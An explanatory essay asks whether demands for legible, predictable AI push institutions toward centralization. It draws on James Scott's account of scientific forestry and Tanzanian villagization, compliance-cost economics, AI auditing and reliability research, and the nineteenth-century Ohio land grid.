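# Does demanding predictable, legible AI push institutions toward centralization?

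## The question and its terms

Legibility is the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how far an outside authority can see, record and compare what an organization or system does. Lawmakers and safety researchers now ask for legible AI, with technical documentation, logs, test results and inspection by outsiders. Many also ask for predictable AI, whose behaviour stays within limits that people can state and test in advance. Critics hold that these demands push institutions toward centralization because large, standardized organizations meet them more easily than small, varied ones. Defenders answer that people cannot govern systems they cannot see into, and that common rules can also help small parties.

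Suppose two firms, one with ten thousand employees and the other with ten, sell the same kind of program for ranking job applicants. A law requires both to document what data went into the system, how they tested it, what errors they know of and who monitors it in use. The file is about the same length for both, because it describes the system rather than the firm. The large firm gives the job to a compliance department that has templates and a salaried lawyer. The small firm takes an engineer off the product for some months or pays an outside lawyer, who must first spend time learning the business, as the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, points out.

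### Legibility, predictability, control and audit

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott treats surnames, standard weights, land registers and planned villages as ways for officials to turn complicated local practice into a grid that a central office can monitor. He compares the results to abridged maps, which show only the parts of life that interest officials and can remake what they depict when backed by law.

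Legibility depends on the observer. MacIver (2020), in *Legibility as a relationship*, measures a system's illegibility by the work a particular observer has to do to understand it. A ten-person firm's system may be clear to its engineers but opaque to an inspector, and if the law requires it to be legible to the inspector, the firm has to explain it.

Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone can read them. *The Khipu Problem* (2026), named after the knotted-cord records of the Andes, makes this point about AI systems whose work is divided among many agents, tools and people. An institution may hold every log and still be unable to reconstruct who did what, or to contest it.

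*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Foreseeing that a delivery robot will lose a parcel is different from explaining the loss afterwards. Predictability also differs from accuracy. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so its owner can learn when not to use it. Another's failures follow no simple pattern, which makes the same average score much less useful.

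Someone can therefore log every step a system takes and still not know whether it will approve the same refund tomorrow. There is good evidence that current AI agents are unpredictable in this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across the models, and overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of releases. Agents tended to pick the same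 kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes a compliance audit harder.

They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a demand for consistency does not by itself favour the biggest models. The finding is not evidence about small suppliers, because all 15 models came from three very large ones.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses "control" to mean the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct it at any time. Control requires predictability, because a supervisor who cannot anticipate failure does not know when to step in. Legibility and control, however, can each exist without the other. A regulator may read the logs of a system that it has no power to switch off, and an owner may have firm control of a system that no outsider can read.

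Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of these models as rigorous verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

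### Four kinds of centralization

Centralization can mean any of four changes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

- Fewer suppliers: fewer firms sell AI systems, or a few firms hold more of the market.
- Fewer or larger user organizations: the hospitals, employers or police departments that use the systems merge, or the small ones stop using them.
- Fewer regulators: one office takes over work that several used to do.
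- More uniform practice: the organizations stay as many as before but come to do things in the same way.

Economists' standard measure of concentration among suppliers is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Ten firms with equal shares give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

Uniform practice has no such measure, and it can spread even when the number of organizations stays the same. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) calls one version of it the "legibility trap". Its evidence is a close reading of public agencies' AI governance documents, whose categories keep the community input that fits them and filter out the kinds that would most constrain the state. That method can show what enters the record, but it is harder to know how differently the agencies would have acted if the missing input had been included.

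Such records often leave out local knowledge, practical know-how that belongs to a place or a task and is hard to write down. Scott calls this *metis*, a Greek word. An engineer at the ten-person firm may know that the program misjudges people who changed careers, because she reads the unusual cases every week, but the official form may have no field for that.

### Five ways legibility could centralize

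The most familiar one is cost. A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the firm. Spread over the firm's sales, it gives

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the fixed compliance cost, q the number of units the firm sells, and c the cost of making and supporting one more unit, including any compliance work that each unit brings. If the market price is p, the firm breaks even when pq = F + cq. Solving for q gives the smallest viable output:

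q = F/(p − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the applicant-ranking file costs €200,000 a year, a licence sells for €500 and each licence costs €300 to provide. A firm must then sell 1,000 licences a year to break even (200,000/200). A firm with 10,000 licences has an average cost of €320, while a firm with 100 has an average cost of €2,300 and cannot stay in business at a price of €500. If customers buy 20,000 licences a year in total, the market has room for at most 20 firms. If the cost of the file doubles, it has room for only ten, and market concentration, measured by the HHI, rises from 500 to 1,000 if the firms are equal in size.

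In practice F varies between firms, though the formula treats it as the same for all. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of firms' wage bills that pays for compliance tasks. The share rises with size, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls. At the peak it is about 47% above that of the smallest firms and, as Fortune (2024) reports, 18% above that of large ones. Large firms therefore have the advantage over mid-sized ones that the formula implies, but the smallest firms spend the smallest share. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists fixed costs, rules tiered by firm size and uneven enforcement as possible causes. The result is limited as evidence against the fixed-cost argument because, as Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic say in a brief on the same study, it does not separately capture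 the fixed cost of setting up a compliance system, which is a large part of F. The study also covers only existing firms, so it leaves out those that F kept from starting.

Buyers are another possible route to centralization. A hospital or city that must answer for the AI it buys has reason to pick a supplier whose paperwork nobody will question. A small firm then loses sales (q falls) even if its own paperwork is in order. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with particularly strong ones for health and defence, which would shut unaudited suppliers out of those contracts. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a registry of frontier models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered. Neither work concludes that buyers would favour well-known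 suppliers, and a certificate might have the opposite effect by making an unknown firm safe to buy from. This route is an inference from incentives, without purchasing data to support it.

Laws on technology often set a broad goal and leave the detail to technical standards, and writing standards takes staff time that large firms can spare. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at the European committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports its finding that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, 55% together. These figures do not separate large companies from small ones. But Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who come from the industry side, also found an imbalance of participation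 and influence in the standards committees in *Making digital regulation work*, and they expect the standards to act as a barrier to entry, particularly for start-ups. The two groups want quite different things from AI law, which makes their agreement on this point more credible.

An office with a dozen staff can watch five big companies far more closely than five thousand small ones, so inspectors also have reason to prefer a few large suppliers. Scott observed that the officials in his cases tended to favour large factories, large farms and central transport hubs, partly because these suited their interests as officials. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that governments favour central control from the start because they would lose their means of enforcement if AI spread through many separately run systems, and could hardly get them back.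 His precedent is the US government's mostly unsuccessful attempt to regain control over ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. This argument about motives applies to the number of suppliers and possibly to the number of regulators.

The last route depends on control more than paperwork. Leaders have always needed other people's willing help. Scott illustrates this with the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly, because any workplace depends on improvisation that no rulebook contains. Workers would lose this leverage if AI did the work and reliably obeyed. Leicht comes close to this point when he describes the pressure to remove people from workflows and the economic and political influence they could lose as a result. This route remains a conjecture. Of the four kinds of centralization, it most closely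 matches larger user organizations, since the need to win people's cooperation is plausibly one of the limits on how large an organization can grow.

### Three ways it could decentralize

Common standards let strangers trade. Hadfield's examples are land registers, which allow owners to borrow against their property, and public registries of loans secured on machinery or inventory. A lender can check either one without knowing the borrower or anyone in the borrower's town. A recognized test report might work the same way for a small AI firm, and it would raise q in the formula.

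Size thresholds lower F for small firms only. A threshold is a limit of revenue, staff or computing power below which a rule does not apply or applies lightly. Such exemptions can help small firms enter a market but then create what Fortune calls "a big hill to climb" as they expand. According to the research brief from the Cato Institute (2024), costs that rise with size also give firms a reason to stay below their efficient scale. That would keep suppliers numerous, with some loss of productivity.

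Software could lower F for everyone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI can let people judge complicated material that would otherwise take them a long time to understand. The paper is about citizens, courts and legislators overseeing government, so applying its argument to a small firm preparing its own file is a guess, though a reasonable one. Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures automated wherever feasible. If software halved F, the smallest viable output would halve too. The gain would disappear if lawmakers responded to cheaper paperwork by requiring more of it.

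### The critics' claim and the reply

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum essay that was drawing comments by July 2023, bluntly claims that regulation favours whatever is already legible to the state. The essay consists of very short stories. In the one headed "Regulations Generally Favor The Legible-To-The-State", a small group asks a fictional AI safety agency for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The agency refuses yet again, while approving huge requests from leading AI labs and defence contractors. One of the researchers says the regulators regard those companies as national assets, and the companies have known the officials for years. She adds that the rules were written with the companies' kind of request in mind, so they fill in a web form that is mostly complete already. She says the agency was created to prevent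 a catastrophe but now has procedures instead of goals.

Only the web form is about legibility. The other explanations are about influence, and they would hold equally well if nobody documented anything. The real case that the essay sets beside this story has the same weakness. US environmental review law has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects, while many similar renewable energy projects get none, which looks like the result of successful lobbying. In another story, a law forbids unlicensed models above a certain amount of training computation, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) disappear, and everybody has to buy from a few companies. The essay presents these stories as archetypes, not forecasts, though its author strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

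Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, makes the political version of the argument, that governments have incentives to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. In the comments, a defender of regulation conceded that it often goes wrong but held that having none would be worse. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, believed that advocates of regulation had given little thought to how regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, might damage their cause.

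Scott only partly supports the critics. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on him to argue against central legibility and for polycentric oversight, in which several bodies each have their own authority under some shared rules. But Scott also wrote that the state's simplifications are as vital to welfare and freedom as to a despot's plans, and that global capitalism may now be the strongest force for uniformity, so a weaker regulator would not necessarily leave more variety.

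The reply to the critics is that a government cannot regulate what it cannot see, and Hadfield explains why AI has become hard to see. Older systems, such as those that score credit applicants, were part of identifiable products and firms. General-purpose models can turn up almost anywhere, nobody fully understands how they work, and the private companies that build the most advanced ones protect them as trade secrets. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot reproduce the largest models in their own laboratories. Most of what governments know therefore comes from what the companies have chosen to tell them. If that is right, then without a legal duty to disclose, knowledge stays with the few largest developers rather than being spread among many small parties.

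The economist Brad DeLong made a historical version of this reply to Scott on Cato Unbound (2010). The emperor Justinian could not see far into the countryside, but this did not make a tenant there named Anoup any freer. Anoup's landlord, Flavius Apion, who was also the head of Justinian's bureaucracy, kept armed men who beat tenants who displeased him. Justinian worried about such private forces but could do little about them.

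## Scientific forestry and planned villages

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), the book DeLong was answering, opens in the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Rulers there got part of their revenue from selling timber and firewood, and they were afraid of running out. Villagers used the same forests for grazing, fodder, medicinal plants and game, but officials mostly ignored these uses because they brought the treasury little money. They wanted to know how much saleable wood they had and how much they could cut each year without depleting it.

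### Measuring the standard tree

Scott describes how one forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, went about it. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and drove the matching nail into every trunk. Each man had set out with a known number of nails, so counting the ones he brought back gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained, starting from the volume of a cone, and foresters checked the answers against real trees. The rest is arithmetic. If the plot has n₁ trees of the smallest size, n₂ of the next and so on, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the volumes of the standard trees, then

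wood in the plot = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + n₄v₄ + n₅v₅

Foresters estimated the wood in a whole forest by measuring a sample plot and scaling up by area. They added what they knew about growth and compiled yield tables, which give the wood per hectare to expect from trees of a given age on land of a given quality. With the tables and a map, a forester could plan decades of felling from an office.

The estimate is accurate only if the plot resembles the rest of the forest, but an old forest of mixed species and ages varies from one slope to the next. Foresters could have taken more samples, but over time they changed the forest instead. They felled the mixed stands, planted a single species (often Norway spruce) all at once in straight rows, and cleared the underbrush.

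The first rotation, the full cycle from planting to felling, was very profitable. Spruce grew fast and its wood was in demand. The logs were alike, so buyers knew what they were getting, and crews who knew little about the woods could work from a manual. According to Scott, foresters had first thought of spruce as a way to restore exhausted mixed woods, but the profits were so good that few of them tried to bring the mixture back. Since a rotation could last eighty years, the planters did not live to see how the next crop would do.

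Scott takes his figure for the second rotation from the German forester Richard Plochmann's 1968 account of his country's forestry. Foresters grade land into site classes by how well trees grow on it. Plochmann wrote that land under pure spruce commonly dropped one or two classes over two or three generations of trees, a loss of 20 to 30% of production.

Scott's explanation is that the first crop had been living off soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. Spruce needles, with no underbrush, did not replace what the trees took out. Trees of the same age and height also tend to blow down together in a storm, and an insect that feeds on spruce has food all around it. Foresters tried to restore some of what they had removed, with nesting boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and with ant colonies and spiders that schoolchildren helped to look after. Villagers lost their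 grazing and medicinal plants as soon as the old forest was cut, rather than a century later.

### Names and land maps

Scott finds the same habit of mind in tax collection. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes many of the details in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a retelling of *Seeing Like a State*. In medieval England, six Christian names covered 90% of men, and a permanent surname let a tax collector tell one John from another and find him again the next year. In Florence, a third of households declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the Tuscan countryside, where the state's reach was weaker. The Spanish governor of the Philippines imposed surnames by decree in 1849, sending each town some pages from an alphabetical catalogue, so that whole towns had surnames beginning with the same letter.

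Maps drawn for land taxes left out customary rights. Under custom, one family might farm a strip in the main season and the whole village graze it after the harvest, while the fruit on a tree belonged to whoever had planted it. The tax map allowed only one owner per plot, and that owner owed the tax. Uniform land records are also useful to the people listed in them. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century.

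### Villages by order

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted scattered farming families to move into villages. His aims were mostly generous. The state could then provide schools, clinics and clean water, teach modern farming and encourage people to work some land in common. He called his version of socialism *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". He had written that nobody could create such villages by force, but few people moved voluntarily, and in late 1973 he made the move compulsory and set a deadline of the end of 1976.

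Scott estimates that at least five million people were moved, and by most accounts it was the largest forced resettlement in independent Africa up to that time. Officials and militia took people to the new sites, and in some places they burned or pulled down the old houses so nobody could return. Planners favoured sites along main roads, which officials could easily reach and inspect. Scott reports that about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so people had to walk a long way to usable fields. Living in scattered homes had let farmers spread their plots over different soils and move on when the soil was exhausted, and had let herders move their animals to fresh grazing.

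His evidence about harvests is mostly indirect. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, at a cost of 1.2 billion shillings, which Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family in the country. But those were also years of drought, and state purchases of maize recovered by 1978, when most people were still living in the new villages, so the weather probably caused much of the shortage. State marketing boards also reduced output by paying farmers low prices, as the political scientist Robert Bates found in much of Africa. The case is stronger evidence that planners chose bad sites than of how the villages affected food production.

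### Four conditions for disaster

Scott thinks the worst planned disasters need four things together:

1. The state has recorded and simplified society and nature enough to rearrange them.
2. Those in charge hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, a great confidence that science and engineering can redesign the whole of social life.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
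4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

He regards the first condition as an ordinary part of modern government, which welfare and public health depend on. His example is the Centers for Disease Control in the United States, whose network of reporting hospitals allowed it to identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS as new diseases. A government that does not know who lives where cannot organize vaccination or famine relief. But he also describes how the Nazi occupiers of the Netherlands used its very accurate population registers to find Jews. Some officials saved people by burning the records.

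Tanzania only partly fits the list. Its state was authoritarian but fairly weak, and peasants resisted by leaving or by doing as little work as they could on the common fields. Scott argues that this is why the result was much milder than Soviet collectivization, which led to mass famine.

A legal duty to document an AI system, passed by an elected legislature and open to challenge in court, meets only the first of Scott's four conditions, so his theory gives no reason to expect a disaster from it. But the theory explains disasters, and centralization can happen without one. In particular, practices may become more uniform even when only the first condition is met. Scientific forestry, for example, spread across much of Europe without anything like the violence of Soviet collective farming.

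### How far the forests declined

Plochmann's 20 to 30% is the only measure of the damage in Scott's forestry story, and forest scientists have not found such losses to be widespread. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization around 2000, covers plantations around the world that foresters had felled and replanted. The first serious reports of decline came from Germany in the 1920s, and later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. Only four major studies provided reliable data. The older literature may exaggerate the problem, because foresters mostly measured sites they were already worried about.

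Some of the declines elsewhere were real and large. In South Australia, the second crop of radiata pine grew on average 30% less than the first. Researchers traced this mainly to grass weeds and to burning the debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter. Once foresters changed these practices and planted better stock, the second and third crops grew substantially better than the first. Reports on Chinese fir in subtropical China describe a drop of about 10% from the first crop to the second and a further drop of up to 40% by the third. Workers there often removed whole trees, including the leaves and sometimes the roots, so very little went back into the soil.

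Foresters on a 62,000-hectare single-species pine plantation in Swaziland left the branches on the ground and used no fertilizer on the plots they measured. On the main soil type, 38 plots had 11% more wood per hectare in the third crop than in the second, despite a severe drought during the third. A few of the newer trees were probably of better stock, which may explain a little of the gain.

Growing a single species does not by itself lead to decline. How people treat the soil matters more, and in South Australia they learned how to treat it by measuring more, not by returning to local custom.

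Scott also writes that Germans came to use the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the worst cases. The word became common in the 1980s, when people feared that air pollution was killing the forests. Pretzsch et al. (2014) recall that scientists at the time were also reporting faster forest growth in Central Europe, which they first took for exceptions. Pretzsch et al. (2018) found that growth was still at an unprecedented level, though drought had caused temporary setbacks.

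The faster growth does not rule out harm from the spruce plantations. FAO attributes it to carbon dioxide, nitrogen in the rain and better planting stock, and their effect could hide a loss caused by repeated planting. FAO also lists the end of litter raking, in which farmers gathered fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor, usually for animal bedding. So one of the customs that foresters ended had been bad for the trees.

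Historians of forestry object instead that Scott makes the foresters seem more alike than they were. Some foresters were warning about disease and poor soil in single-species stands in the 1880s. Richard Hölzl, who studied German forestry of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, found that local ecology and social conflict soon changed the plans. Early long-term trials gave the planters some support, since on many sites pure spruce produced far more wood than any mixture. But after travelling through Europe in 1921, Henrik Hesselman, a scientist at Sweden's state forestry institute, mocked plantations whose trees stood in lines like soldiers. He wanted higher yields for industry and thought the rational way to get them was to mix species and suit the method to the site.

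The German model did not produce uniform forests abroad either. Vandergeest and Peluso's *Empires of Forestry* studies its spread to what are now Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where foresters adapted it to local ecology, economies and politics, creating hybrids. After the Second World War, the FAO and similar bodies linked these hybrids in an international network. Organizations can therefore share a doctrine and an international office while working in rather different ways, so common paperwork is weak evidence of uniform practice.

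Recent losses in Germany are easier to document. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports national forest inventory results showing that spruce stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022, to just over one billion cubic metres. It forecasts plentiful supply until 2035, but half the present stocks and supply from 2050. The article blames climate change. Foresters had planted much of the spruce in lowlands that are too warm and dry for it, and trees of one species are vulnerable to the same drought and the same beetle. Pine stocks grew by 24 million cubic metres over the same ten years, although Germans also grow a lot of pine in single-species stands. The spruce losses therefore seem to come from planting the wrong species in the wrong place, and planting it uniformly put more of the forest at risk.

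### Markets standardize too

Sappi, a paper company, owned the plantation in Swaziland. It needed no government persuasion to plant one species in even-aged blocks, because identical trees are cheap to fell and pulp. In the nineteenth century, Chicago's grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that they could mix many farmers' crops in one silo and trade the receipts. The political scientist Henry Farrell uses this history, from William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis*, to argue that long-distance markets depend on abstract categories as much as governments do. Scott agrees, and adds that capitalists need their simplifications to be profitable.

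Suppose Plochmann's figure is right and a private owner knows in advance that the first spruce harvest, after 80 years, will bring €100 and the second, 80 years later, only €75. At 3% interest, the first harvest is worth about €9.40 at planting, and the €25 shortfall in the second about 22 cents. An owner who looked only at returns would plant the spruce. This calculation leaves out storms, insects and the villagers' losses, but it shows that a perfectly informed and completely decentralized market could have produced the same forest.

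DeLong complains that Scott's argument is largely that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner can gather the scattered knowledge of particular times and places that prices bring together. Scott does not accept that markets are therefore the remedy, because they can destroy *metis* without any help from planners. He describes a Malaysian villager, Mat Isa, who saved a mango tree from red ants by setting out dried palm leaves, in which black ants laid their eggs, and then leaning the leaves against the tree. The black ants drove the red ones off. Learning to do this took years of watching ants, and a farmer who can buy a cheap spray has little reason to make the effort.

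Another economist, Suresh Naidu, doubts that a complex, technologically advanced society should take Scott too seriously. He would build high modernism "better and different". Scott admits that modern life depends on large states and markets, and he values democracy as a check on officials, but he has no general answer to how much simplification is enough.

### Did the records come before the rulers' ambitions?

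In all of these cases, rulers wanted revenue or control before anyone started measuring. German princes already drew income from their forests, and Nyerere had already decided that people should live in villages. The colonial government that issued the 1849 decree in the Philippines ordered teachers to forbid pupils to use any other name, and threatened to punish teachers who enforced this half-heartedly. Alexander takes the point furthest in his Slate Star Codex review, arguing that rulers used high-modernist talk of progress as cover for schemes they wanted anyway, and that these schemes failed the people but made them easy to tax and command.

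The desire for control cannot fully explain why governments kept repeating failed schemes. Nyerere publicly admitted the cost of the food imports, which would be unusual for a ruler who cared only about control. In Scott's account, Tanzania's planners had a picture of how a modern village should look, and almost no evidence could change it. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, argues in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) that the danger Scott describes comes from combining high modernism with state power, and that Scott does not object to science itself.

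Rulers wanted tax revenue before they had detailed records, but the records changed how they could collect it. A medieval king without records of the villages had to collect taxes through dukes, barons and headmen, each of whom kept a share. Once he had surnames, land maps and standard measures, he could send his own collectors. Of the four kinds of centralization, this comes closest to fewer regulators, because one office took over work that many local lords had done.

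Local measures also let lords exploit peasants. Custom fixed how many baskets of grain a French peasant owed, so lords made the baskets bigger. The basket used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Just before the Revolution, peasants complained about such measures in petitions to the king. For them, a uniform measure meant protection from lords who changed the size of the basket, though it also meant more power for Paris.

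### Scott among the algorithms

Farrell published *High Modernism made our world* in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, shortly after Scott's death in July 2024. He compares Silicon Valley's belief that algorithms can make the world more efficient and harmonious with the confidence of 1960s planners. Both trusted what Scott calls *techne*, knowledge that can be fully written down as rules. Farrell also compares Facebook's failed ambition to create a world of shared connections with planned cities such as Brasília.

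Farrell is less sure about large language models. A model is a simplified representation of its training text, but it does not consist of rules, so it is not *techne*. Farrell does not think it is *metis* either. He leaves open whether such models will capture tacit knowledge better than older bureaucracies did or worsen the problems Scott described. If they do capture some tacit knowledge, a law that asks developers to state in advance what a model will do may most restrict the model's use of that knowledge, because nobody can write it down.

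In *The slovenly wilderness*, the critic Rob Horning builds on the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who argued that algorithmic systems impose a simplified map of the world and then penalize the people who do not fit it. Horning thinks AI companies want to make local knowledge unnecessary, so that ability is concentrated at the centre and everyone else depends on it. He does not expect them to succeed. Scott had noticed that the more officials insist on a detailed official order, the more unofficial practice it takes to keep up the appearance of one. Horning likewise expects people to develop new local know-how as they work around AI systems, but he warns that those whom the data misrepresent will suffer first. He is extrapolating from Scott's cases and has no field evidence.

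Both essays compare AI companies to foresters and the public to the forest. Critics of AI regulation instead compare the companies to the forest and the regulator to the forester. Scott's evidence applies less easily to their version, because a company can usually copy its logs and test results for an inspector without changing its product, whereas the foresters had to fell a wood to make it fit their tables. The parallel is closer for the people around the system, such as the engineer who knows which job applicants the program misjudges. If a form has no room for what she knows, her employer has less reason to keep her reading the unusual cases.

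A reader of Farrell's newsletter pointed out that software start-ups already have informal ways of finding local knowledge. They try things by hand with a few customers, watch what those customers do, and build only what works into the product. This approach respects local knowledge more than the planners in Tanzania did, but it also moves that knowledge from the customers into a product that one company owns and sells to everybody.

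## The land survey in Ohio

The land maps Scott describes mainly helped tax collectors. In Ohio, the United States government simplified land in a similar way in order to sell it, and economists have estimated what this was worth to landowners. Libecap and Lueck (2011), in *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, treat nineteenth-century Ohio as a natural experiment because similar land there fell under two systems for marking boundaries.

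### Two ways to mark out a farm

Most American colonists defined plots of land by metes and bounds, the traditional English method. Metes are measured distances, and bounds are features of the landscape. A deed might start at a white oak on a creek bank, run a certain distance north to a heap of stones, and then follow a neighbour's line. The settler chose the ground and a surveyor measured it afterwards, so plots could have any size or shape. Some overlapped, and others left small pieces of unclaimed land between them.

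The federal grid began with the Land Ordinance of 1785. Surveyors laid out townships six miles square, aligned with latitude and longitude, and divided each into 36 sections of one square mile (640 acres). The government could then sell whole, half or quarter sections. Someone in Philadelphia who saw an advertisement for the north-east quarter of section 14 in a numbered township knew that it was a square of 160 acres and could find it on a map. A buyer could also check the area easily because a square is simple to measure, according to American Heritage's *The Measurement That Built America* (2026).

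Ohio has both systems. It was the test state for the federal grid, but surveyors used only metes and bounds in one large area, the Virginia Military District, as Burke (1997) explains in *Ohio Lands*, a booklet for the state auditor. Virginia had kept this district, between the Scioto and Little Miami rivers, to pay its Revolutionary War soldiers in land. A political bargain therefore decided which farms got which system, and Libecap and Lueck could compare metes-and-bounds plots with adjacent grid plots.

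### What the grid was worth

They estimated that the grid raised land values by 23% compared with metes and bounds, a figure that Libecap (2018) repeats in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*. Part of the advantage has lasted into the twenty-first century. In a 2009 working version of the study, they also found more roads, more land sales and fewer legal disputes where surveyors had used the grid.

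To explain such gains, Libecap, Lueck and O'Grady (2011), in *Large-Scale Institutional Changes*, a study of land surveys across the British Empire, use a model of what a settler does without a grid. Settler i chooses a plot with perimeter pᵢ, area aᵢ and location lᵢ so as to make this as large as possible:

∫₀ᵀ v(pᵢ, aᵢ, L; q) e^(−rt) dt − c(pᵢ, aᵢ, L; τ)

Here v is the value the plot yields at each moment, q the quality of the land, r the interest rate, T the number of years that count, c the one-time cost of marking the boundary, and τ the ruggedness of the ground. L is the list of all the settlers' locations. Each settler chooses only their own location, but the others' locations affect what the plot is worth and what it costs to mark. A settler who follows a winding creek to get the best soil may leave the neighbour with a useless sliver, and has no reason to consider that loss.

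Even without a grid, settlers on flat land with no neighbours would choose square plots, because a square has the shortest boundary of any rectangle with the same area. A 160-acre square needs two miles of fence, while a strip a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide needs two and a half. Getting everyone's squares to line up is harder. The grid aligns them, so neighbours can share fences and roads can run between farms without cutting through them. Settlers under metes and bounds could have straightened their lines later by trading strips of land, but every trade took bargaining and a new survey.

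Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, object that the two parts of Ohio differ in at least three ways. Grid plots are uniform in size, they are rectangular, and they leave no gaps. These differences make it hard to say how much of the 23% came from making plots easy to identify, since a farmer who never sold or borrowed would still gain from a better-shaped plot.

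### How a common standard helps a small owner

A buyer from far away has to find out where a plot is, how large it is and whether anyone else claims it. This costs about the same for a small plot as for a large one. If land is worth v per acre to the buyer, checking a plot costs k and the plot has a acres, the most the buyer will pay per acre is

v − k/a

Suppose v is $1.50 and checking a plot costs $40. The buyer will pay up to $1.25 an acre for a plot of 160 acres and almost $1.48 an acre for one of 1,600 acres. If the grid cuts the cost of checking to $8, the buyer will pay up to $1.45 an acre for the small plot and just under $1.50 for the large one. The owner of the small plot gains 20 cents an acre, and the owner of the large one gains 2 cents.

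Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most because they have fewer sales to spread them over, and the same is true of small sellers and the cost of dealing with strangers. A central standard that lowers the cost of checking can therefore help small owners most. It also leaves decisions to them. The survey set the boundaries of each farm, but the owner still chose what to grow and when to sell. The same reasoning applies to lenders. Libecap argues that because so many Americans owned land, ordinary people could borrow against it and so take part in capital markets.

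The grid centralized only some things. The federal government carried out the survey, setting up a General Land Office in 1812 to run it, and the grid made the shape of farms more uniform. But ownership remained widely spread. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave public land to people who lived on it and farmed it, settlers filed about 2.76 million claims between 1863 and 1920. The claims covered 438 million acres, an average of 159 acres each, which is almost exactly a quarter section.

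That spread came from the land laws, and the same survey could have served large landowners equally well. Across much of the West, Congress gave railroads alternate squares of the grid and left the rest to homesteaders. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith 2026) uses this checkerboard to compare land that started with a few owners to land that started with many. Early concentration lowered modern land values by 4.5% and fixed capital, such as buildings, by 23%. Large owners often rented to tenants for a share of the crop, and Smith attributes the losses to the weak incentives in such contracts.

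An easily identified plot also doesn't help much if the law makes it hard to trade. In the late 1800s the federal government divided Palm Springs, California, into alternating blocks, half for the Agua Caliente tribe and half for a non-Indian landowner. Both halves were equally easy to find on a map, but *Checkerboards and Coase* reports that land use was inefficient until the government removed federal limits on leasing the tribe's land.

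### Georgia drew its squares the wrong size

Georgia also used a grid, for a reason that bears on the critics' worry about well-connected companies. In the 1790s, land companies bribed a majority of the state's legislature to let them sell off vast areas of the frontier. Other speculators bribed local officials to approve claims, some of them to land that did not exist. Georgia's politicians then looked for a method that was very hard to corrupt. Surveyors cut each new area into equal plots, and officials drew names from one barrel and plots from another. Officials added blank slips to the plot barrel until it held as many slips as there were names, so keeping people's names out did little to improve anyone else's odds. A surveyor could still be bribed to draw a bigger plot, but whoever paid the bribe couldn't be sure of winning it.

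Uniform rules can limit favouritism because they leave officials with fewer decisions to sell. Officials at the fictional AI safety agency, by contrast, judged each request for computing power separately, which left plenty of room for influence.

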